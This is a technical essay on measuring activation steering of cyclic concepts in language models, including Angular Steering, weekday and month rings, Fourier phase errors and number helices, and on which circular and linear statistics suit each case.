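Some steering methods rotate activations to control behaviour that has no cycle. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, work in a fixed plane of the activation space. One axis, b₁, is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting kinds of prompt. The other, b₂, is at right angles to it and comes from how that difference varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, the edit is

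h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The edit turns p to the angle θ and leaves its length and the rest of the activation unchanged. The angle θ is a position on the circle, not an amount of turning, so the activation's starting angle doesn't affect the result.

In one experiment, Vu and Nguyen built a plane for sadness and happiness, tried angles from 0° to 350° in steps of 10°, and had another model score the happiness of the generated text. The score was low at 0°, climbed until 140°, and stayed high until it fell between 290° and 310°, after which it remained low. The angle is circular, because 350° and 0° are neighbouring settings, but the outcome is measured on a linear scale from sad to happy.

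An ordinary correlation between angle and score would miss this effect almost completely. For an idealised version of the curve, with straight slopes between the reported angles and a score from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.02. It would also change if the experimenter counted the angles from somewhere else. A suitable regression uses a wave:

y = M + A · cos(θ − θ₀) = M + c · cos θ + s · sin θ

Here M is the average score, A is the size of the effect and θ₀ is the angle with the highest predicted score. The second form is an ordinary regression with two predictors, and its coefficients c and s give A = √(c² + s²) and θ₀ = atan2(s, c). The regression's R² does not depend on which angle is set to zero.

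The wave explains 83% of the variance in the idealised happiness curve, but it doesn't capture how the score takes 140° to rise and only 20° to fall. Missing the steep fall near 300° matters in practice because a small change in the setting has the largest effect there. Adding the cosine and sine of 2θ raises the explained variance to 92%.

The response curve also needs a measure of fluency at each angle beside it, because the score alone doesn't show that a setting is usable. In the basic version of the method, which rotates every activation, two models with three billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide arc of the circle. Rotating in a random plane is a useful control. In Vu and Nguyen's main experiments, it had little or no effect on the behaviour in five of the six models.

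### Comparing two angles

When both quantities are circular, the simplest analysis uses the differences ψ − φ between the output angle and the requested angle. Their mean direction is the offset, and their mean resultant length, R, measures how consistently the output follows the request. For a full sweep round the ring, R is 1 if the output turns at the same rate as the request and 0 if it never moves. Like the coefficient of determination, R², it is insensitive to steps, so an output that moves in seven sharp steps still gives R = 0.97.

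Standard circular correlations need more care. The one in Berens's CircStat toolbox first subtracts each variable's mean direction. In an evenly spaced sweep over the whole ring, the requested rotations cancel and have no mean direction, so the software subtracts an angle that comes from rounding errors. If the output follows the request perfectly with a constant offset, the correlation equals the cosine of the mismatch between two such arbitrary angles and can be anything from −1 to 1. A version that compares pairs of trials avoids the means:

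ρ = Σ sin(φ_i − φ_j) sin(ψ_i − ψ_j) / √(Σ sin²(φ_i − φ_j) · Σ sin²(ψ_i − ψ_j))

The sums run over all pairs i < j. The result is 1 for perfect tracking, whatever the offset, and −1 if the output turns by the right amount in the opposite direction. It is undefined when the edit has no effect, which is a good reason to prefer the R of the differences.

### Why a cosine cannot stand in for an angle

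Many steering methods don't take an angle as a setting. Some instead move the activation until its cosine with a target direction reaches a chosen value, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with Angular Steering by converting each angle θ into the target cos θ. It uses only angles from 0° to 180°, because different angles on the full circle can have the same cosine.

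A cosine measures how far the activation is from a direction but not on which side, so a curve plotted against it would place two different settings at the same point and average their effects. For example, 90° and 270° both have a cosine of 0, but the idealised happiness score is 0.64 at 90° and 1 at 270°. Similarly, on a weekday ring, Tuesday and Sunday have about the same cosine with Monday.

Limiting the range removes the ambiguity but leaves Angular Steering with only half of its settings, and its best angle may be in the other half. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the method often had little effect, could therefore understate how much effect it can have. Testing both halves and reporting them separately would show whether it does.

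The same folding occurs when an experimenter measures the outcome as an unsigned distance from the start. Naowarat and colleagues find word boundaries in continuous speech by tracking the angle between each activation and the first one in the recording. This angle always lies between 0° and 180°, so during a steady rotation it rises to 180° and then falls, and each return to a low value marks the end of a word. But the angle also dips when the rotation reverses halfway, so they had to discard dips that were not low enough. A response curve based on angular error from the source value would confuse a full turn with a reversal in the same way.

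### Seven steps round the week

Gupta and colleagues report the most detailed response curves for a cyclic concept. In layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activation at the weekday's name around the fitted ring at constant speed, and measured the effect at the full stop that ended the sentence. The sentences mentioned a day but did not require one as an answer, because requiring one might itself force the output into seven values.

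The output moved in steps, hardly changing while the activation was near the average for a day and changing quickly between those averages. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother curve. The activations between the edit and the output showed the same pattern, which became stronger from layer to layer, so the steps did not arise only in the final conversion to probabilities.

Their vertical axis, however, shows the accumulated Hellinger distance between successive output distributions, not the rotation achieved. This distance can only grow, so the curve shows where the output changes quickly, but not whether it moves forward through the week or by the right amount.

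The researchers then measured sensitivity directly using the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in a later activation responds to a tiny change in each number of an earlier one. They calculated it from layer 2 to layer 28 for 70 prompts, at 56 positions round the ring and 17 distances from the centre. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures sensitivity to changes in all directions together. On a map of the plane, this quantity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes, hence the paper's title.

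The depth of the minima depends on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, on the ring itself.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days' averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
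| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast of 3.71 applies only to movement along the ring, which is the movement ring steering uses. Over all directions, the contrast in Llama is just 12%, so the minima on the map are consistent but shallow. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, has almost no contrast except along the ring.

The logits of the seven weekday names in the vocabulary account for much of the size of the effect, but not for all of its seven-peaked shape. When Gupta and colleagues removed these names from the output and recalculated the probabilities, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The logit of each weekday name changed most near its own day, while the tokens that rose and fell seven times per lap were mostly unrelated to weekdays.

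The steps also appeared with the weekday questions from Wurgaft and colleagues' *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Editing the day named in the question at layer 2 gave a contrast of 3.56 along the ring, while editing the answer at the last token in layer 28 gave a smooth curve. These edits differ in token as well as layer. No single token would allow both, because steering at the named day produced the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 onwards, and steering at the last token never worked before layer 18. The growth of the steps from layer to layer after a single edit is therefore better evidence that depth is responsible.

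### Does the ring hold the time of day?

If the weekday ring represented time continuously, Monday evening would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, using phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the unmodified weekday names. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and the late ones closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

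They conclude that Mistral can place intermediate times where one would expect them. They also note that ordinary mentions of the days lie at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, and that their definition of a multi-dimensional feature does not require continuity. The experiment did not compare other modifiers or change any activations, so it could not establish that the position of an intermediate time had any effect.

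Gupta and colleagues added both tests in Llama. Using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different hours, they found the same tendency, but the shift was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. If the ring worked as a clock, each hour would take up about 2.1°, so the largest shift would correspond to three hours, even though the times covered nearly a whole day. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation by similar amounts. Llama did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the plane of the ring.

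The steering test used prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The researchers moved the activation at the weekday up to halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day. If the ring were continuous, rotating by half a day should change the predicted time a great deal. But the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

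Another edit of the same size did change the predicted hour, so the lack of any effect along the ring is much harder to attribute to weak edits or an insensitive score. This edit's direction was the average difference between late and early versions of a day, minus the part that runs along the ring. Moving towards "early" made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier, and moving towards "late" made it 1.1 hours later, with the same pattern in all twelve sentence openings. This is unsurprising, since the direction came from phrases about time.

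### The predicted hour as a circular mean

The score in this experiment uses circular statistics, which is rare in steering evaluations. Gupta and colleagues added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm", "7 p.m." and "19:00", and looked at further tokens where several times begin the same way. They then took the mean direction of the 24 hours, weighted by probability.

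They also kept only twelve of 32 candidate prompt openings, leaving out those whose unsteered output concentrated on a single hour, since such an output leaves little room for change. The cutoff was a concentration of 0.55, presumably a mean resultant length or a largest probability, because a κ of 0.55 would describe an almost flat distribution. The filter is reasonable, but it favours the prompts on which a mean direction is least stable.

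Suppose an edit moves 1% of the probability on a 24-hour clock from six hours before the mean hour to six hours after it. The predicted hour shifts by about 9 minutes if the original distribution has an R of 0.5, but by almost an hour and a half if R is 0.05.

Even when R is moderate, a shift in the predicted hour may not be a rotation. Suppose a model gives 07:00 and 17:00 a probability of 50% each, so that the predicted hour is noon. If steering moves ten percentage points from 07:00 to 17:00, the predicted hour becomes almost 14:30, although neither peak has moved and the hours between them still have no probability. The reported shifts of −1.8 and +1.1 hours could come from a similar change in the balance between early and late trains.

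This weakness makes the size of the off-ring shifts hard to interpret. But an unstable score tends to exaggerate effects, so the finding of a change under 0.02 hours along the ring is more convincing, unless large shifts in opposite directions cancelled across prompts. Reporting R before and after each edit would address the instability, and reporting the average absolute shift would reveal any cancellation.

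### What is left of continuity

Positions between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. However, wording that left the day open moved Llama's activations towards the centre of the ring instead of along it. When the wording made two days equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence settled on one day. On a flat, regular ring, an even mixture of two days would be 10%, 38% or 78% closer to the centre for days one, two or three apart, and its angle would be halfway between them. The measured angles stayed near one of the days. The result held for five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, although clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate clearly.

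Activations from ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and replaced the day with each of the other six. After they subtracted what the seven versions of an excerpt had in common, the activations formed seven clusters.

These findings weaken both earlier arguments for a continuous ring, though not equally. The shift that Engels and colleagues reported has the direction they described, but in Llama it is small, non-temporal phrases also produce it, and moving along the ring does not change the predicted hour. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues reported accurately describe layer 28, where little computation remains before the output, but they do not imply that the model uses the positions in between. Their published curves are also averages over 16 prompts, which could have hidden abrupt steps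 in individual prompts. The lower path energies they found for ring steering are compatible with either view, since a jump between two usual outputs adds no path energy.

Gupta and colleagues do not regard the ring as an artefact. They caution that the higher sensitivity between days could be specific to the curve they drew through the averages, and that it is not yet clear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays also have only seven values, so they are where one would most expect separate states. The paper leaves continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

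Images may well give a different answer, because an orange image is a real intermediate case between yellow and red, while the only comparable steps between Monday and Tuesday are times of day. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of vision-language models, used sequences of 11 images that gradually change from yellow through orange to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing man to a lying one. It found the representations consistent with continuity, although training on language could have collapsed them into separate categories. None of these sequences closes into a cycle, and this part of the study did not involve steering.

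Some evaluations sample positions between a concept's values without requiring those positions to have a meaning. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, draws random points on a curve through the average activations for each value and steers a model to each point. It then checks that the outputs contain only valid values of the concept and cover all of them. A model whose output jumps from Monday to Tuesday halfway between the two would pass both checks, and so would one whose output changes gradually.

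Circular scores can be used even if the model does not represent the days continuously. Angular error assumes that Friday is one day from Saturday and three from Tuesday, which is true of the calendar however a model stores the days. The mean direction and R use the same order and spacing. A mean direction halfway between Friday and Saturday summarises the probabilities of the two days, and does not imply that the model has a state between them.

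When a requested rotation falls between two values, scoring it depends on whether the concept is continuous. A rotation of half a day doesn't correspond to any weekday, so its angular error is undefined, and a flat stretch in the response curve there isn't a failure to steer. For weekdays and months, it seems best to fit the slope only to whole-step rotations and describe the curve between them separately. For hue or longitude, a rotation halfway between two named values has a correct output, so jumping from one named value to the next would be an error.

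## Which period the intervention changes

When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B first adds 6 to August's number, 8, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and only later converts the result, 14, to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, traces this calculation and finds that the activation represents the sum as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. An experimenter who edits the sum therefore changes angles on those circles but measures the effect on months, which have a period of 12.

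Each circle represents a number's remainder after division by the circle's period. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the number 17 lies at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, and at 7 on the circle of period 10. The angle, or phase, of a number n on the circle of period T is 2πn/T. Researchers call the sines and cosines of these phases Fourier features.

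### From August to 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They trained small subspaces of the activation to carry either an input or the result, and scored them by interchange intervention accuracy. At the last token, just before the block of neurons in layer 18, copying the subspace for the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93% of test pairs, and copying the one for the number of months gave it in 98%. Just after that block, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while a subspace for the result now worked in 85% of pairs. A subspace for the result also worked at this point for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

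This locates the calculation. To identify what kind of number it produces, the researchers copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, and at layer 18 such transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

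Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but the addition prompt produced different numbers for them. This is the best evidence against a calculation on a twelve-month circle, where both sums would be at the same point.

The researchers also used the circular probes of Engels and colleagues to look for a ring of answers at the last token, but they could not reliably find one until layers 22–25. Not finding one earlier is weak evidence on its own, because Mistral's circle for the answer day was also hidden until Engels and colleagues subtracted what the inputs explained. But it fits the steering results described above, in which edits worked at the named day in early layers and at the last token in late ones. The model seems to start with a ring, convert it to a number, and then convert that number back to a ring.

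### Setting the phases of a sum

To steer the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes for each period on addition prompts, one to read the sine of the sum's phase and one to read the cosine. Take the prompt "What is four months after March?", which has a sum of 7, and suppose the target sum is 6. The edit starts by reading both probes from the layer 18 activation at the last token. The two readings, ŝ and ĉ, give the radius of the current position on that circle:

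r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²)

The new phase is θ = 2π · 6/T. At period 10 the phase moves from 252° to 216°, at period 5 from 144° to 72°, and at period 2 from 180° to 0°. The edit keeps the measured radius but multiplies it by a factor α, so the new readings should be

s* = α · r · sin θ

c* = α · r · cos θ

The last step moves the activation a along each probe's direction w until the probe gives the new reading. For the sine probe this is

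a ← a + (s* − ŝ) · w / ‖w‖²

and the cosine probe works the same way. After doing this for every period, the experimenter lets the remaining layers run. (The formula in the paper's main text has ‖w‖ in place of ‖w‖², which changes the strength of the edit unless the probe has length 1. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.)

The intervention set periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays. It also set 20 and 50 for months and hours, and 20, 50 and 100 for addition. All reported main results use α = 10.

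The researchers judged success from a heat map with one row per target, showing the output probabilities averaged over all prompts. All four tasks had a strong diagonal, which means the probability went to the intended answers. The probes were trained only on addition, so their effect on months and weekdays is good evidence that the tasks share these features.

The diagonal is much less informative about how reliably the edit works. Steering largely failed on the prompt "three months after January", but on "seven months after January" the output followed most targets. Reporting exact match and mean angular error for each prompt would show such differences.

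The need for the factor of 10 is another reason for caution. Feucht and colleagues take it as a sign that the features at layer 18 do not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. Using positions ten times as far out as natural ones shows that the model can respond to these phases, but not how much it normally depends on them.

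Weekdays are also hard to number. When the researchers copied results from weekday questions into addition prompts, the sums came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. For steering, they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, because this gave the most consistent results. They admit that this is messy and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results removes any constant error from the score, and the best of several numberings will look somewhat good by chance. An evaluator could choose the numbering using half of the prompts and calculate the score on the other half.

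### Angular error outside, phase error inside

A score on the output month cannot show which internal quantity an edit changed. Suppose the intended sum is 14, so the correct output is February. The table gives the angular distance between 14 and some other sums, first on the calendar and then on the circles used in the month edits.

| Sum inside the network | Month | Period 12 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 |
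|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 0° | 0° | 144° | 72° | 144° | 86° |
| 15 | March | 30° | 180° | 72° | 36° | 18° | 7° |
| 24 | December | 60° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° | 72° |
| 74 | February | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 72° |

The sums 2 and 14 have an angular error of zero at period 12 but are 72° apart at period 10. An edit that produced 2 instead of 14 would get a perfect score for February, even though it set most of the phases wrongly. An edit that produced 24 would match 14 on the three shortest circles but give the wrong month.

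The published month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so they could not reveal such confusions. Steering to both 2 and 14 would be more informative, because the output should be February each time even though the edits differ.

It therefore seems best to report a phase error for each period alongside the angular error of the output. If θ_T is the phase that the probes read at period T and n′ is the intended sum, then

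ε_T = θ_T − 2πn′/T

wrapped to lie between −180° and 180°. Real positions deviate somewhat from the ideal ones, so the average phase of unedited prompts with the same sum may be a fairer reference than 2πn′/T.

When the edit sets the phases, reading them immediately afterwards only checks that the code applied the edit correctly. Reading them a few layers later is not much more informative, because each layer adds to the activation and the vector from the edit largely remains, especially when the edit uses ten times the natural radius.

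Phase errors are more useful when the edit acts elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter changes "August" to "September" at the month's token in an early layer. If the model then computes 15 instead of 14, the phase at the last token should turn by 36° at period 10 and by 180° at period 2, while the output should turn by 30°, from February to March. If the output stays at February, the phases show whether the edit failed to change the sum or the model failed to convert the new sum to a month.

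Phase errors should be kept separate for each period. A sum that is off by 1 has a phase error of 180° at period 2 but only about 7° at period 50, so an average in degrees would mostly reflect the short periods. At period 2, the sine is zero at every whole number, so the phase only gives the sign of the cosine, which is positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones. At any period, the phase means little when the radius is close to zero.

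Editing one period at a time can show what each contributes. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they switched off two neurons that write to the period-2 circle. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The short period apparently helps the model distinguish adjacent answers, so a large phase error in that period can shift the output by only one month.

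A complementary experiment would leave periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged and rotate only the longer ones, by 180° at period 20 and 72° at period 50. This changes 14 to 24, so the output should change from February to December. If it doesn't, the longer periods probably matter less than assumed in the edit.

### An error of exactly 100

In the transfer from months to addition, the model sometimes gave 114 when the expected sum was 14. Feucht and colleagues call this a "+100" echo. The model often put extra probability on the higher number, in some cases more than on the correct sum. The same happened with weekdays and hours.

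This error is very large on the number line, but the phase errors would all be zero. All six periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase at each one. The researchers suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for calendar questions, because their sums are small.

The hundreds could also come from the addition prompt that receives the copied result. Both numbers are drawn evenly from 1 to 100, so about half of all sums exceed 100. If the copied subspace replaces the tens and units but leaves some trace of the original hundreds, echoes should be more frequent when the original sum exceeds 100. Splitting the published results by the size of the original sum would test this.

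Linear and circular averages both obscure the echo. If 90% of the answers are right and 10% are exactly 100 too high, the mean absolute error is 10, the same as if every answer were off by 10. The mean circular error with period 100 is 0, the same as if every answer were right. Reporting the shares of exact sums and echoes separately avoids both problems. The figure of over 60% for months combines the two, so the share of exact sums must be lower.

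Arithmetic alone is also not enough to translate an echo into a month. Dividing 114 by 12 leaves a remainder of 6, which would mean June, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would have answered the month question with June. The extra hundred appeared only after the researchers moved the result into an addition prompt.

### Mistakes past December

Llama makes many more mistakes when the sum passes the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues report the accuracy of the unedited model by the size of the sum, counting January and Monday as 1:

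| Sum falls in | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

This pattern resembles wraparound bias, but it cannot be an artifact of the score. The figures are based on exact matches, so the model is outputting the wrong month.

Larger sums also tend to involve adding more months, which could itself be harder. In the published figures for additions of one to twelve months, the model answered 82% of 144 questions correctly. It correctly answered all 66 questions whose sum is at most 12, so it must have got only about two thirds of the other 78 right. But large additions are more common among those 78, so they could still explain some of the errors. A cleaner comparison would hold the number of months added fixed and vary the starting month.

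Failure rates also vary across models and tasks. For additions of one to seven days, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 86% for Llama, 77% for Qwen and 59% for Mistral, even though it compared only the logits of the seven day names. Wording also affects accuracy. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama answered 81% of month questions correctly with the standard prompt, but only 19% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

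These mistakes limit what a steering score can show. The unedited model gives the right month for 75% of questions with a sum of 16. If an edit sets the sum to 16 and the model answers April in 75% of trials, the edit may have worked every time. Copying sums from addition prompts into month questions produced errors much like the unedited model's, and success declined as the sum grew. The decline therefore seems to come from the size of the sum rather than from the edit. The natural baseline is the unedited model's accuracy on questions with the same sum before it is reduced to a month (16 rather than 4).

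The source of the mistakes is less clear. When Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied the result into addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, it had computed 30 but had not converted it to June. This suggests that the mistakes arise during the conversion in later layers.

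Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found evidence that fits this explanation less easily. They extended the questions to sums of up to 96, on which Llama's overall accuracy was 36.3%, and trained a small addition to the weights of a single layer. Training on the correct months for sums up to 24 fixed nearly all mistakes in the next cycle if the layer was among the first fifteen, but hardly helped in later layers, where the conversion should take place.

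The two findings may be compatible if the sum is often clear enough to come out as a number in an addition prompt but too blurred to convert to a month. The circles of base-10 periods did become sharper in the trained models. Todd and colleagues also took the 16 directions in which the original model's activations differed most from those of a trained model, and copied the trained model's values along them into the original model. Accuracy rose to between 65% and 69%. Most of the gain remained when they replaced the copied values with averages for each sum, so a clearer sum appears to account for much of the improvement.

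Copying only the sharper circles barely raised accuracy, from 36.3% to 37.3%. This could mean that small phase errors are not enough for good answers. But the copied circles represented the starting month and the number of months, not their sum. Feucht and colleagues found that edits to the starting month lose most of their effect once layer 18 has combined the inputs, so the result may be weak evidence about the phases of the sum. Repeating the test with the sum's circles would settle whether small phase errors are enough.

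### Numbers that advance and repeat

Ordinary numbers have an order without a cycle, but their last digits repeat every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in the activations of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the activation for a number n as a helix:

h(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/T₄), sin(2πn/T₄)]

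The first entry grows steadily with n, and the others repeat with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C is fitted to the activations.

To test whether the model uses this shape, they replaced the activation at one number in an addition prompt with the fitted activation and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so the line adds only a little for addition. But for whole-number division by five, the polynomial and the helix both raised it by 4.55, so the relative importance of the circles and the line depends on the task.

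A line can fit a model's representations of numbers closely and still be too imprecise for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. Yet adding two positions on this line gave the right number less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. If the R² describes how well the line predicts the number, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is small compared with the whole range but too large to tell 17 from 18.

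A training experiment by Todd and colleagues offers some support for this. They adjusted Llama's activations for the starting month and the number of months towards an ideal shape, without giving the model the correct answers. Accuracy on the month questions reached 73.3% when the targets lay on circles and 60.5% when they were evenly spaced on a line.

A purely circular score has the opposite weakness, because it misses errors of a whole period. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% exactly 10 too high. At period 10, all of these mistakes have a phase error of zero. The logits rose and fell with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the correct one also had high logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that the model was failing to carry a digit.

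If Llama made the same kind of error in its sums, a mistake of ten would shift a month by two, a weekday by three and an hour by ten. Counting these shifts would be an easy way to test this, since Feucht and colleagues observed that Llama's errors at high sums are regular.

For numbers, the error on the line and the phase error together distinguish cases that either measure alone would confuse. The following answers are constructed:

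| Answers | Mean absolute error | Mean phase error at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All off by one | 1 | 36° |
| 90% right, 10% off by ten | 1 | 0° |
| All off by ten | 10 | 0° |

The helix fits less well at the last token in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods of addition. An evaluator should therefore check the output number itself, even when the line and all the phases look right.

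Helices also occur outside arithmetic. Todd and colleagues studied how Llama counts the characters since the last line break in text wrapped to a fixed width. Two components of the average activations rotate about once every 155 characters, while a third rises almost steadily. They score the output in characters on a line, which is right because line length is not cyclic. If the pattern continues beyond the 150 characters they fitted, counts of 20 and 175 have the same phase and differ only in the third component. An edit from 20 to 175 that ignored the third component would leave the count wrong by 155 characters, even though the phase error would be zero.
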